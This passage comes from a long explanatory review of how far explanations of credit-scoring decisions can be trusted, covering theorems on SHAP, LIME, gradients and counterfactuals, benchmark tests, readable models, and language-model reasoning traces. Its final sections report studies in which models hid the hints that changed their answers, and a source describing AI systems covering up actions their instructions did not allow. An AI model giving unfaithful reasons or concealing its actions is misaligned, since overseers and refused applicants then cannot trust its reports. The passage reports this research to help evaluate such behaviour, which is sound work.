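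The same construction works with more inputs on a model that adds up one curve per feature. It requires a model flexible enough to change its output for some inputs without changing it for others, and enough customers far from the applicant to move the average. Neural networks are flexible enough, but the theorem doesn't apply to the credit formula with three constants, which is too rigid because its weights are the same for every applicant.

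Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should first define what they want to find out. Querying the model repeatedly can then answer the question better than many attribution methods. The officer can re-enter the application with $5,000 in the account, then $6,000, and compare the scores. This takes few queries for one feature, but many for every combination of features. The tests also don't constrain the scores between the tested values unless the provider guarantees a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score can move by at most 0.02 per $1,000, testing every $1,000 ensures that any score in between is within 0.01 of the score at the nearest tested value.

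### What an explanation rules out

This theorem does not cover counterfactuals and anchors, because they don't divide an output among the features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, first posted August 2025, revised November 2026) uses a definition that covers both.

Their definition starts from a set F of all the models that the officer considers possible, such as all decision trees. Seeing the applicant's score narrows F to the models that give her this score. Seeing the explanation narrows it again, to the models that would also have produced this explanation:

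$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Here f is the bank's model, x₀ is the applicant and E is the explanation. We draw other applicants at random and consider every list of scores that a model could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough draw, there is some chance that it rules out at least one of these lists. Otherwise it is uninformative, meaning that with probability one every list remains possible, however many applicants are drawn.

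A tool that repeated the score as its explanation would be perfectly faithful to the model but would rule out no more models than the score itself does. Other explanations rule out some models and still fail the test. For example, a decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its slope at the applicant's balance of $4,000.00 is 0. A slope of 0 rules out trees that jump at exactly that balance but not trees that jump one cent higher, and the two kinds of tree would treat almost any list of applicants identically.

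### How the proofs work

Each negative proof starts with a model that gives the other applicants arbitrary scores, then changes the model, without affecting those scores, until it produces the required explanation.

For gradients, the altered region around the applicant is so small that it contains nobody else in the draw. Within that region, a differentiable model (one whose curve has no jumps or corners) can have any slope. Limiting the model's steepness doesn't help, because the slope can still change abruptly from one gentle value to another. Günther and colleagues count LIME among the methods that compute variants of gradients.

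A counterfactual shows the model's decision for one input besides the applicant's own. A smooth curve or a deep tree can fit any finite number of points, so one more doesn't constrain the model's decisions on other inputs. A counterfactual does constrain them if it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, because everyone closer to the applicant must then get the same decision as she did. Practical search methods can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

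An anchor with a precision of 0.95, the threshold Ribeiro and colleagues used, allows exceptions for 5% of the people who satisfy the rule. A deep tree can place these exceptions in tiny boxes around exactly the applicants the bank asks about. An anchor with a precision of 1 has no exceptions, so it is informative.

SHAP takes more work because it averages over customers far from the applicant. In its marginal version, however, her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her, such as a balance of $4,000.00. If features are continuous, a random draw contains no such people. A deep tree can therefore give everyone in the draw any score without changing her SHAP values, as long as it adjusts other outputs to keep the average the same.

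| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Steepness and curvature both have known limits |
| SHAP, marginal version | Any decision tree | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Any decision tree | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed nearest | Any differentiable function or any decision tree | The tree has a known maximum depth, or steepness has a known limit and the tool reports the counterfactual's score |

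Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap. SHAP fails even for generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature, if each curve can be a tree of unlimited depth. A bank with such a model should ask for the curves themselves, which anyone can plot and read.

Depth matters because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight. Once the scores for a sample of applicants include all eight, no other output can be adjusted to correct the tree's average. Because the SHAP values determine what that average must be, some lists of scores are then impossible.

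This is less reassuring for the tree ensembles common in credit scoring. Attaching each tree to the leaves of the one before turns 100 trees of depth 6 into a single tree of depth up to 600. SHAP is still informative for such a tree in the formal sense, but the proof relies on a draw that uses up all the tree's outputs, and the tree can have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ leaves, a number with 181 digits.

### Applying the theorems to one model

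The theorems are about classes of models, but the bank has bought only one model, and the class F describes what the bank knows about it. Suppose the model is a tree of depth 3. If the provider discloses the depth, the SHAP values for the 0.31 are informative, but if it discloses only that the model is a decision tree, the same values are not. The theorem therefore shows that the bank can't rule out from the explanation alone that the explanation is misleading, not that it is misleading.

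The standard is also strict, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Ordinary testing would fail it too. Even after seeing the model's scores for a million applicants, the bank could not rule out any score for the next one, since for every possible score, some very deep tree gives her that score and matches the other million. Testing is still useful because a random sample gives an error rate with a known margin. The framework has no equivalent for explanations yet, and Günther and colleagues leave it to future research whether many explanations together could make some models improbable.

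Real bank data also differ from the data in the proofs because applicants often share exact values, since ages come in whole years and many other features are categories. If every feature has a fixed number of bands and every combination of bands occurs among the customers, SHAP is informative. In the loan rule with high or low income and savings, it can be inferred from the refused applicant's values of +0.125 and −0.375 that the model approves a quarter of all customers. The values still mislead her about the effect of a pay cut. Günther and colleagues stress that being informative is a minimum requirement. An explanation can meet it without being useful to its reader.

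SHAP values can also mislead outside contrived classes of functions. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* describes earlier findings that, for some specific models, exactly computed SHAP values misrepresent which features have more influence.

Despite these limits, the tools can still help find faults. When LIME indicated that a classifier of newsgroup posts relied on the word "Posting", its developers could check this against the data. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what the methods measure. The criticism is fair where someone can test what each explanation suggests, but a refused applicant can't test the explanation she is given.

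### When the provider retrains the model

Banks often retrain their models, which creates a further problem if features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features by overall importance can at once match each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They checked their four-line proof by computer. If two features carry nearly the same information, some equally good models rely more on the first and others more on the second, so a ranking that matches each model must change between them.

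If a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings on the same data and the debt ratio first in the rest. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features are then reported as tied.

The average suits a report on which features matter to this kind of model. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because only one model refused the applicant and an average over 25 models may not describe that one. Caraker and colleagues note that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model.

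### What the provider would have to disclose

A provider can make an explanation informative by disclosing a limit on the model's behaviour along with it. Suppose the applicant's score of 0.31 rises by 0.0171 for each extra $1,000 in her account, as it does under the credit formula. Without a limit on curvature, the slope reveals nothing about a balance of $5,000. If the provider guarantees that the slope changes by at most 0.001 per $1,000, then with t thousand dollars more, and nothing else changed, her score must lie within

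$$0.31 + 0.0171\,t \;\pm\; 0.0005\,t^2$$

The upper end stays below 0.50 until t reaches about 8.8, so the bank can tell her with certainty that another $8,000 would not be enough. But the lower end never rises above 0.46, so the bank can't promise her that any particular amount will be enough. To make such a promise, it needs a tighter limit or a direct query.

Counterfactual explanations need less additional information from the provider. With $19,000 in the account, the formula gives her a score of 0.60. If the provider discloses this score and guarantees that it changes by no more than 0.02 per $1,000, she will get the loan with any balance within about $4,900 of $19,000. A guarantee that a higher balance never lowers the score would be even more useful, because every balance above $19,000 would then qualify. For gradients, Günther and colleagues show that stating how far from the applicant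 the explanation remains stable has the same effect as a limit on the whole model. A provider could print that distance beside the explanation.

The bank can't confirm any of these guarantees with queries, since a steep step could lie between two tested values. Someone with access to the model's internals has to check them. Providers may also be reluctant to disclose information. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a company refusing a loan has little motive to reveal the real reason, because applicants could use it to change just enough to be accepted. But even an honest provider has to disclose more than the explanation, because explanations computed in good faith also lack the necessary information.

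### Rudin's case for readable models

Günther and colleagues set out to prove one version of a conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every input only if it is already simple. If that is right, a bank might as well buy a simple model. Rudin had argued for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reasoning that an explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants don't know whether theirs is wrong.

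The argument works well against surrogate models, which imitate the whole black box. Rudin's example is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS might have produced the same scores without using race. The argument is weaker against counterfactuals, because a counterfactual doesn't imitate anything and is true of the model at the point it describes. The theorems fill this gap by showing that a true statement about one point may be no guide to any other.

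Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity, at least for tables of meaningful features such as a bank's records. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

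When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Other researchers have found larger differences in accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes the accuracy of simple models as often modest or low, particularly on complex tasks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), however, cites a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate by only a limited margin. It also cites a public policy comparison that found no direct trade-off.

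How much performance a readable model loses depends heavily on the data and on which readable model one tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, scoring them from 0 to 1 with equal weight for each class. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942, but a decision tree reached 0.844. Across the datasets, the better of those two readable models trailed the best black box by 0.015 to 0.19. A lender might accept the smallest gap and would probably refuse the largest. Rudin would object that such comparisons use fixed datasets, so they leave out the improvements that come from reading a model and repairing its data.

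XNNTab, a neural network that its designers classify as fully interpretable, was never more than 0.064 behind the best black box, but a loan officer might still be unable to follow it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that a transparent model may need further processing before people understand it, and that calling a model transparent assumes an observer who judges it to be so. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 kinds of readable model on 216 datasets and found that those designed to be especially compact took significantly longer to train.

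The theorems also allow for a model between a readable one and an unrestricted black box. A neural network with guaranteed limits on its steepness and curvature would be as unreadable as any other, but its gradients would be informative. A bank that can't get an accurate readable model could ask for this kind of network instead.

### Models the bank cannot replace

A bank that has bought its model can't simplify it, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts who could build a readable one. Providers have little reason to offer one, because nobody would pay per use for a model made of three published rules. Rudin therefore proposes changing the law. The stricter of two proposals would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, and selling a black box in those cases might count as false advertising. The milder proposal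 would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stricter proposal, placing the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely be used for such decisions. A small lender with only login access could hardly prove that no readable model would do as well. A large bank could try by training a readable model on its own repayment records and comparing it with the scores it buys. The comparison would be incomplete because those records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bank can also demand the figures from Rudin's milder proposal in its purchase contract, without waiting for a law.

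*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can learn from approximate explanations if they test the resulting hypotheses by experiment. Oh limits this argument to open and accessible models used in science, so it doesn't cover a bank's proprietary model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that legal proceedings may require an explanation of a model already in use. So even if the bank switches to a readable model next year, it will still need an inspection tool to explain the 0.31 to an applicant who challenges this year's refusal.

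## Experiments that test explanations against known answers

The theorems about inspection tools concern worst cases, but a bank that has to explain a model's score also wants to know how often the tools go wrong on ordinary models. This is hard to measure because nobody knows the true reason for most models' outputs, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. Researchers instead build a model whose rule they already know, remove the features that an explanation lists as important and watch the output, or scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes.

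### Planting a known rule

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of the neural networks in *XAI-Units* by hand instead of training them, so each network follows a known rule exactly. One network adds up weighted inputs. In another, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one, as when salary counts for more in a young customer's credit score than in an older customer's. In a third, one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. A fourth computes a logical AND, like a loan rule that requires both high income and high savings.

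They ran several tools on 1,000 inputs per network and calculated each tool's error, which is the average squared difference between its numbers and the correct ones. An error of 0 is perfect, and errors are comparable only within a column.

| Tool | Weighted sum | Changed weight | Cancelled feature | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
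| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

All four tools explained the weighted sum correctly, but none did so for the cancelled feature. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them probably comes from estimation error. A bank that runs Kernel SHAP through a login should check whether the values still change when it increases the number of queries.

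The known answers also exposed a software fault that would have gone unnoticed on a real model. DeepLIFT, another tool for neural networks, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues traced this to how Captum, a popular package, applied a normalisation step, and the error fell to 0 when they corrected it.

However, the networks banks buy are trained, not built by hand. Most tools did worse when the team tested them on ordinary networks trained on the same data, but it is hard to tell whether the tools or the networks were responsible. A trained network may have learned a different way to make the same predictions as the planted rule, and a tool that correctly reports this will score lower.

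Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, accepted this risk and tested tools on trained networks. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, designed one of the tools, AGOP-IxG, which multiplies each feature's value by a filtered version of the model's slope. The test data were 5,000 artificial records with 20 features, only five or six of which determined a record's class. The classes followed a linear rule in the first task, curves such as sines and squares in the second, and products of features in the third. The table gives the percentage of total importance that each tool assigned to features whose true share was 0.

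| Tool | Linear rule | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| SHAP | 16.0 | 40.9 | 49.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| Input × gradient | 29.9 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| LIME | 17.2 | 61.9 | 62.9 |

LIME's rankings worsened most when the rule changed. The correlation between its feature ranking and the true ranking fell from 0.70 for the linear rule to 0.23 for the products, which makes sense because LIME fits a linear model.

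These figures probably overstate the errors. The networks had fit their training records perfectly, including labels to which Katakam had deliberately added noise, so they may have used some of the irrelevant features. The true shares are also partly a matter of convention, even though the formulas are known. For the curves and products, Katakam calculated them by multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the true formula, which resembles what AGOP-IxG does. In the formula sin(x₀) + x₁², for example, the sine peaks at x₀ = 1.57, where its slope is 0, so this method gives x₀ a share of 0. Yet raising x₀ from its average of 0 to 1.57 adds 1 to the result. A tool that compares inputs with the average, as SHAP does, would attribute roughly that much to x₀ and score worse for it.

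### Removing the important features

If an explanation names the features that a decision depends on, removing them should weaken the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula for a common score of this type, called comprehensiveness:

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

R is the set of features the explanation names, s(x) is the model's support for the decision it made, and x with R removed is the input without those features. A higher result is better. Since a credit model needs a value for every feature, "removing" one usually means replacing it with a standard value such as the average.

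The credit formula gives a score of 0.31 to the applicant with $50,000 in income and $4,000 in her account, so the model's support for refusing her is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. In this example, the average customer again earns $60,000 and has $9,000. If the bank replaces her balance with the average, her score rises to 0.40 and the support for refusal falls to 0.60, so the explanation "your balance" has a comprehensiveness of 0.09. The comprehensiveness is 0.04 for her income and 0 for her age, which the formula doesn't use. The bank can run this test with a login, as long as it can see the score.

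The method can fail when features interact. Under the loan rule, an applicant with a low income and low savings is still refused if the bank replaces either one with "high". Each feature then has a comprehensiveness of 0, although low savings alone are enough for a refusal. Replacement can also create unrealistic customers, as partial dependence plots do.

Retraining avoids the second problem. In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", researchers replace the features that a tool ranks highest with their averages across all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Katakam did this with two public datasets, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults, removing between 5% and 50% of the features. If a tool ranks features well, accuracy should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the accuracy curve. The areas for the five tools ranged only from 0.394 to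 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. No tool dominated, and AGOP-IxG, the leader on the artificial data, came last on the income data and third on the credit data, where LIME came first.

ROAR tests a ranking averaged over all customers, and it uses newly trained models, so the near-tie doesn't mean that the tools are equally good at explaining one refusal. Redundant features make the result even harder to interpret. On the income data, removing the top 5–10% of features raised accuracy for four of the five tools, from 81.5% to about 82%, probably because the retrained network could rely on correlated features instead.

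A tool can also score well because it works the same way as the test. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 real datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports the change in output. Their first faithfulness score also replaces features, and compares the changes in output with the tool's numbers for those features. On records that all the models classified correctly, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, depending on how accurate the models were. Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. Pereira and colleagues attribute much of feature ablation's lead to its similarity to the test. On their second score,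 which removes features in order of importance, the tools performed almost the same, with averages of 0.488, 0.495 and 0.500 in one typical group of models.

They also measured stability by altering each record slightly 20 times and recording how far the explanation moved. LIME's explanations moved by 0.12 to 0.45 on average and Kernel SHAP's by 0.99 to 1.40. Sovrano and colleagues, by contrast, rated SHAP among the most stable tools and LIME among the least. The settings may explain the difference, because Kernel SHAP had only 200 queries per record and the datasets averaged 93 features. LIME's low faithfulness scores show that a stable explanation can still be wrong.

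The quality of the explanations depended more on the dataset than on the model's accuracy. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found a similar difference between datasets when it tested SHAP and LIME on groups of equally good models. Both tools failed a faithfulness test in 6% of cases on Californian house prices. On wine quality, where the models had 11 correlated chemical features, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. A bank therefore can't assume that an error rate from a published benchmark holds for loan applications.

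Researchers who compete on a score may also start designing tools to raise it. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined newer versions of Integrated Gradients, a method that explains an image by fading it in from a black picture and adding up the model's slopes along the way. The newer versions replace the straight fade with a curved path produced by a large image generator, and their designers reported big gains on removal scores. But on three datasets and two image classifiers, a straight fade from random noise did as well or better without any generator, so the gains had come from the starting picture. One of the newer versions, DiffIG, had been trained on the same score its designers used to evaluate it, and it kept 96–99% of its best result with the trained guidance switched off.

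### Scrambling the model

An explanation should change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images, and checked whether the maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

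Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model. They had looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects. Integrated Gradients fell in between. A bird remained visible in its maps after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

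Later work has weakened the case for the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task and the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still runs the randomisation test on a new method, but only as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings. A pass was never strong evidence, since even a tool that turned the model's weights into meaningless numbers would produce a different map for a different model.

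### When tools disagree

Trusting whatever several tools agree on may not spare a risk team the need for known answers, because the tools often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen tools disagree about the same output. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

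The data scientists mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs, so the researchers turned these comparisons into measures. If SHAP's top three features are balance, income and debts, and LIME's are balance, debts and age, the tools share two of three, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only balance has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.33.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six tools on several models and datasets. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The tools generally disagreed more on German loan data, which had 20 features. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of answers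 the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the tools calculate different things. Under the loan rule, for example, LIME and SHAP gave income different weights for the same applicant, and both were correct by their own definitions. The bankruptcy example is more serious because the lender has to say in a refusal letter whether the bankruptcy hurt the application.

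*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools agree more often. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Kernel SHAP and LIME, for example, both fit linear models to altered inputs, so they could easily make the same mistake. Katakam calls it circular to judge tools by whether they agree.

### When tests disagree

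Tests of faithfulness can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three common scores, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, can each rate a different explanation of the same output best. Sufficiency is the reverse of comprehensiveness. It keeps the features the explanation names, replaces the others and measures how much support the decision loses. A small loss is good because it means the named features are nearly enough on their own. Infidelity treats the explanation's numbers as predictions of how the output will change when features change, and averages the squared errors.

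The example has four features, here called A to D, and a model whose support for its decision is 20. Replacing A alone lowers the support by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. When only two features keep their original values, the support is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. Three tools each produce an explanation, and the scores that need a list of features use the top two from each.

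| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation predicts the effect of replacing each feature on its own exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second gives A a 2 instead of a 12 and is off by 1 for both B and C, so its infidelity is (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²)/4 = 25.5. But A is important only in combination with other features. Keeping only A and B leaves a support of 1, so the first explanation has the worst sufficiency, 20 − 1 = 19. Removing C and D leaves the same two features and the same support of 1, so the third explanation has the best comprehensiveness, also 19.

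None of these scores contains a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of features can mean that the decision depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that the numbers assigned to them predict how changing them would affect the decision. A bank has to decide which meaning it intends before it can test whether its explanation is true.

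Their invented model proves only that the scores can conflict, but they also do so in practice. In *VARSHAP* (2025), Kernel SHAP often ranked first on one faithfulness score while the paper's own method ranked first on another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness scores for explanations written by language models led to opposite conclusions in 48% of cases on one dataset.

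The choice can determine which reasons a refused applicant receives. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons for refusal letters with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but either one alone has no effect. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two weaknesses, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems. Because the letter omits that figure, it gives her no reason to check it for a clerical error.

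Ranking features by the effect of replacing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. The model might impose a penalty when either of two weaknesses is present. If she has both, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither appears in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the two rankings. A bank could calculate both and mention any feature that ranks near the top of either.

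They are more definite that the applicant should be compared with someone just above the cut-off, because a refusal letter explains why she was refused instead of approved. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this comparison, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. Comparing her with such a strong applicant could make the letter stress shortfalls that many successful borrowers share.

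### Testing a model with no known answer

The bank has no known correct explanation for its own model's decisions, and having only a login rules out several of the tests. The bank can't scramble the model's weights without access to them, or retrain the model without its training data. It can still change features and see whether the score changes, which is enough to catch some false explanations. If a refusal letter cites the applicant's balance but the model uses her postcode instead, changing the balance leaves the score at 0.31, and the officer has good reason to doubt the letter.

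If the score does move, the bank has learned only how the model responds to those particular replacements. The explanation may still omit important features or fail to hold for the next applicant. Benchmarks can't help rule out these problems unless the bank's model resembles the ones the researchers tested, which the bank can't check. The researchers also had no motive to hide how their models worked, whereas a provider can build a model that makes harmful decisions but gives harmless-looking explanations.

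An honest provider could run a more realistic test by labelling records like the bank's according to a rule of its own, training a model of the same type as the bank's on them, and publishing how often the tool finds the rule. The bank would then have an error rate for the right kind of model and data. But the provider can plant only rules it thinks of. A tool that reliably detects a planted rule about account balances might still miss a combination of postcode and employer that the bank's model learned to use as a substitute for ethnicity.

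## Experiments on language models and the reasons they give

Unlike a credit formula or a random forest, a language model can write out reasons for its own decision. The bank could have a language model read each applicant's whole file, including payslips, bank statements and a letter from the employer, and return a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons. The officer would then get an explanation without running any inspection tool. However, the model generates those reasons the way it generates all its text, one word fragment at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that they match what determined the recommendation.

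### What the bank can see through an API

The bank would usually reach such a model through an API, which lets its software send text to the provider's computers and get text back. Every API returns the answer, and some also return token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If it assigns 0.62 to "refuse" and 0.36 to "lend", the officer knows that the case was close. The 0.62 isn't the chance that the applicant will default, and it is of little use when the model writes out its reasoning before the recommendation, because that reasoning has usually settled which word comes next.

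Many models write such a reasoning trace, but the bank may not be able to read it. In 2025 the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary can omit a crucial sentence. A bank that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) on its own computers can read the whole trace. Providers change these settings between models, so the bank should check the documentation for the version it uses and specify the outputs it needs in the contract.

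If the model works as an agent, taking actions such as opening files or searching a register, the bank can log every action. Organisations typically have a second model review an agent's actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The log can show that a stated reason has no basis, for example if the refusal cites a bankruptcy but the file doesn't mention one and the agent never opened the insolvency register. The bank should keep the log where the agent can't edit it, since Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up actions that their instructions didn't allow.

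The bank can also change the file and see whether the recommendation changes, as it would with a credit model. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, so one comparison proves little. Suppose the bank runs each version 20 times, and the model recommends refusal 14 times for the original file and 4 times for the same file with a higher balance. The balance then very probably affects the recommendation, regardless of the reasons the model gives.

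### Planted hints

Researchers use the same idea to test whether a model's stated reasons are complete. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the model's reasons would mention the hint. A bank could run this test by adding the sentence "A senior underwriter thinks we should refuse this one" to a file that the model had approved.

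Turpin and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 of whether language models disclose the hints that influence their answers. One hint was a set of example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models followed the pattern, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning trace 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so an officer can't judge a trace's completeness by its length.

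Young (2026) repeated the Anthropic test in *Lie to Me*, using 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Five written hints pointed to a wrong answer. One said that a Stanford professor believed it was correct, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A third put it in a tag labelled as the answer key. The fourth said that an automatic grader expected it, and the fifth that someone had obtained it by breaking into the answer database. These hints made the models switch to the wrong answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total.

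Young then used two automatic judges to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. One searched for words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The other, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by keyword search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
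| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in a tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Traces acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint according to one judge, but second least often according to the other. A trace that mentions the professor's view but presents the answer as independently reached would pass a keyword search and fail the stricter test. A trace that mentions an underwriter's remark is enough for an officer who only wants to know that the remark was in the file. A refusal letter has to meet the stricter standard because it states why the bank refused.

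Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of hints by the stricter judge, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this study but 39% in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. In some cases, a model may not have mentioned the hint because the hint didn't affect its answer. It might have switched answers on a hard question anyway, and about a third of random switches would land on the hinted answer.

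Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young recounts, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A bank that tests its model only with misleading remarks could therefore overestimate how often the model mentions correct ones.

### What the trace contains and the answer leaves out

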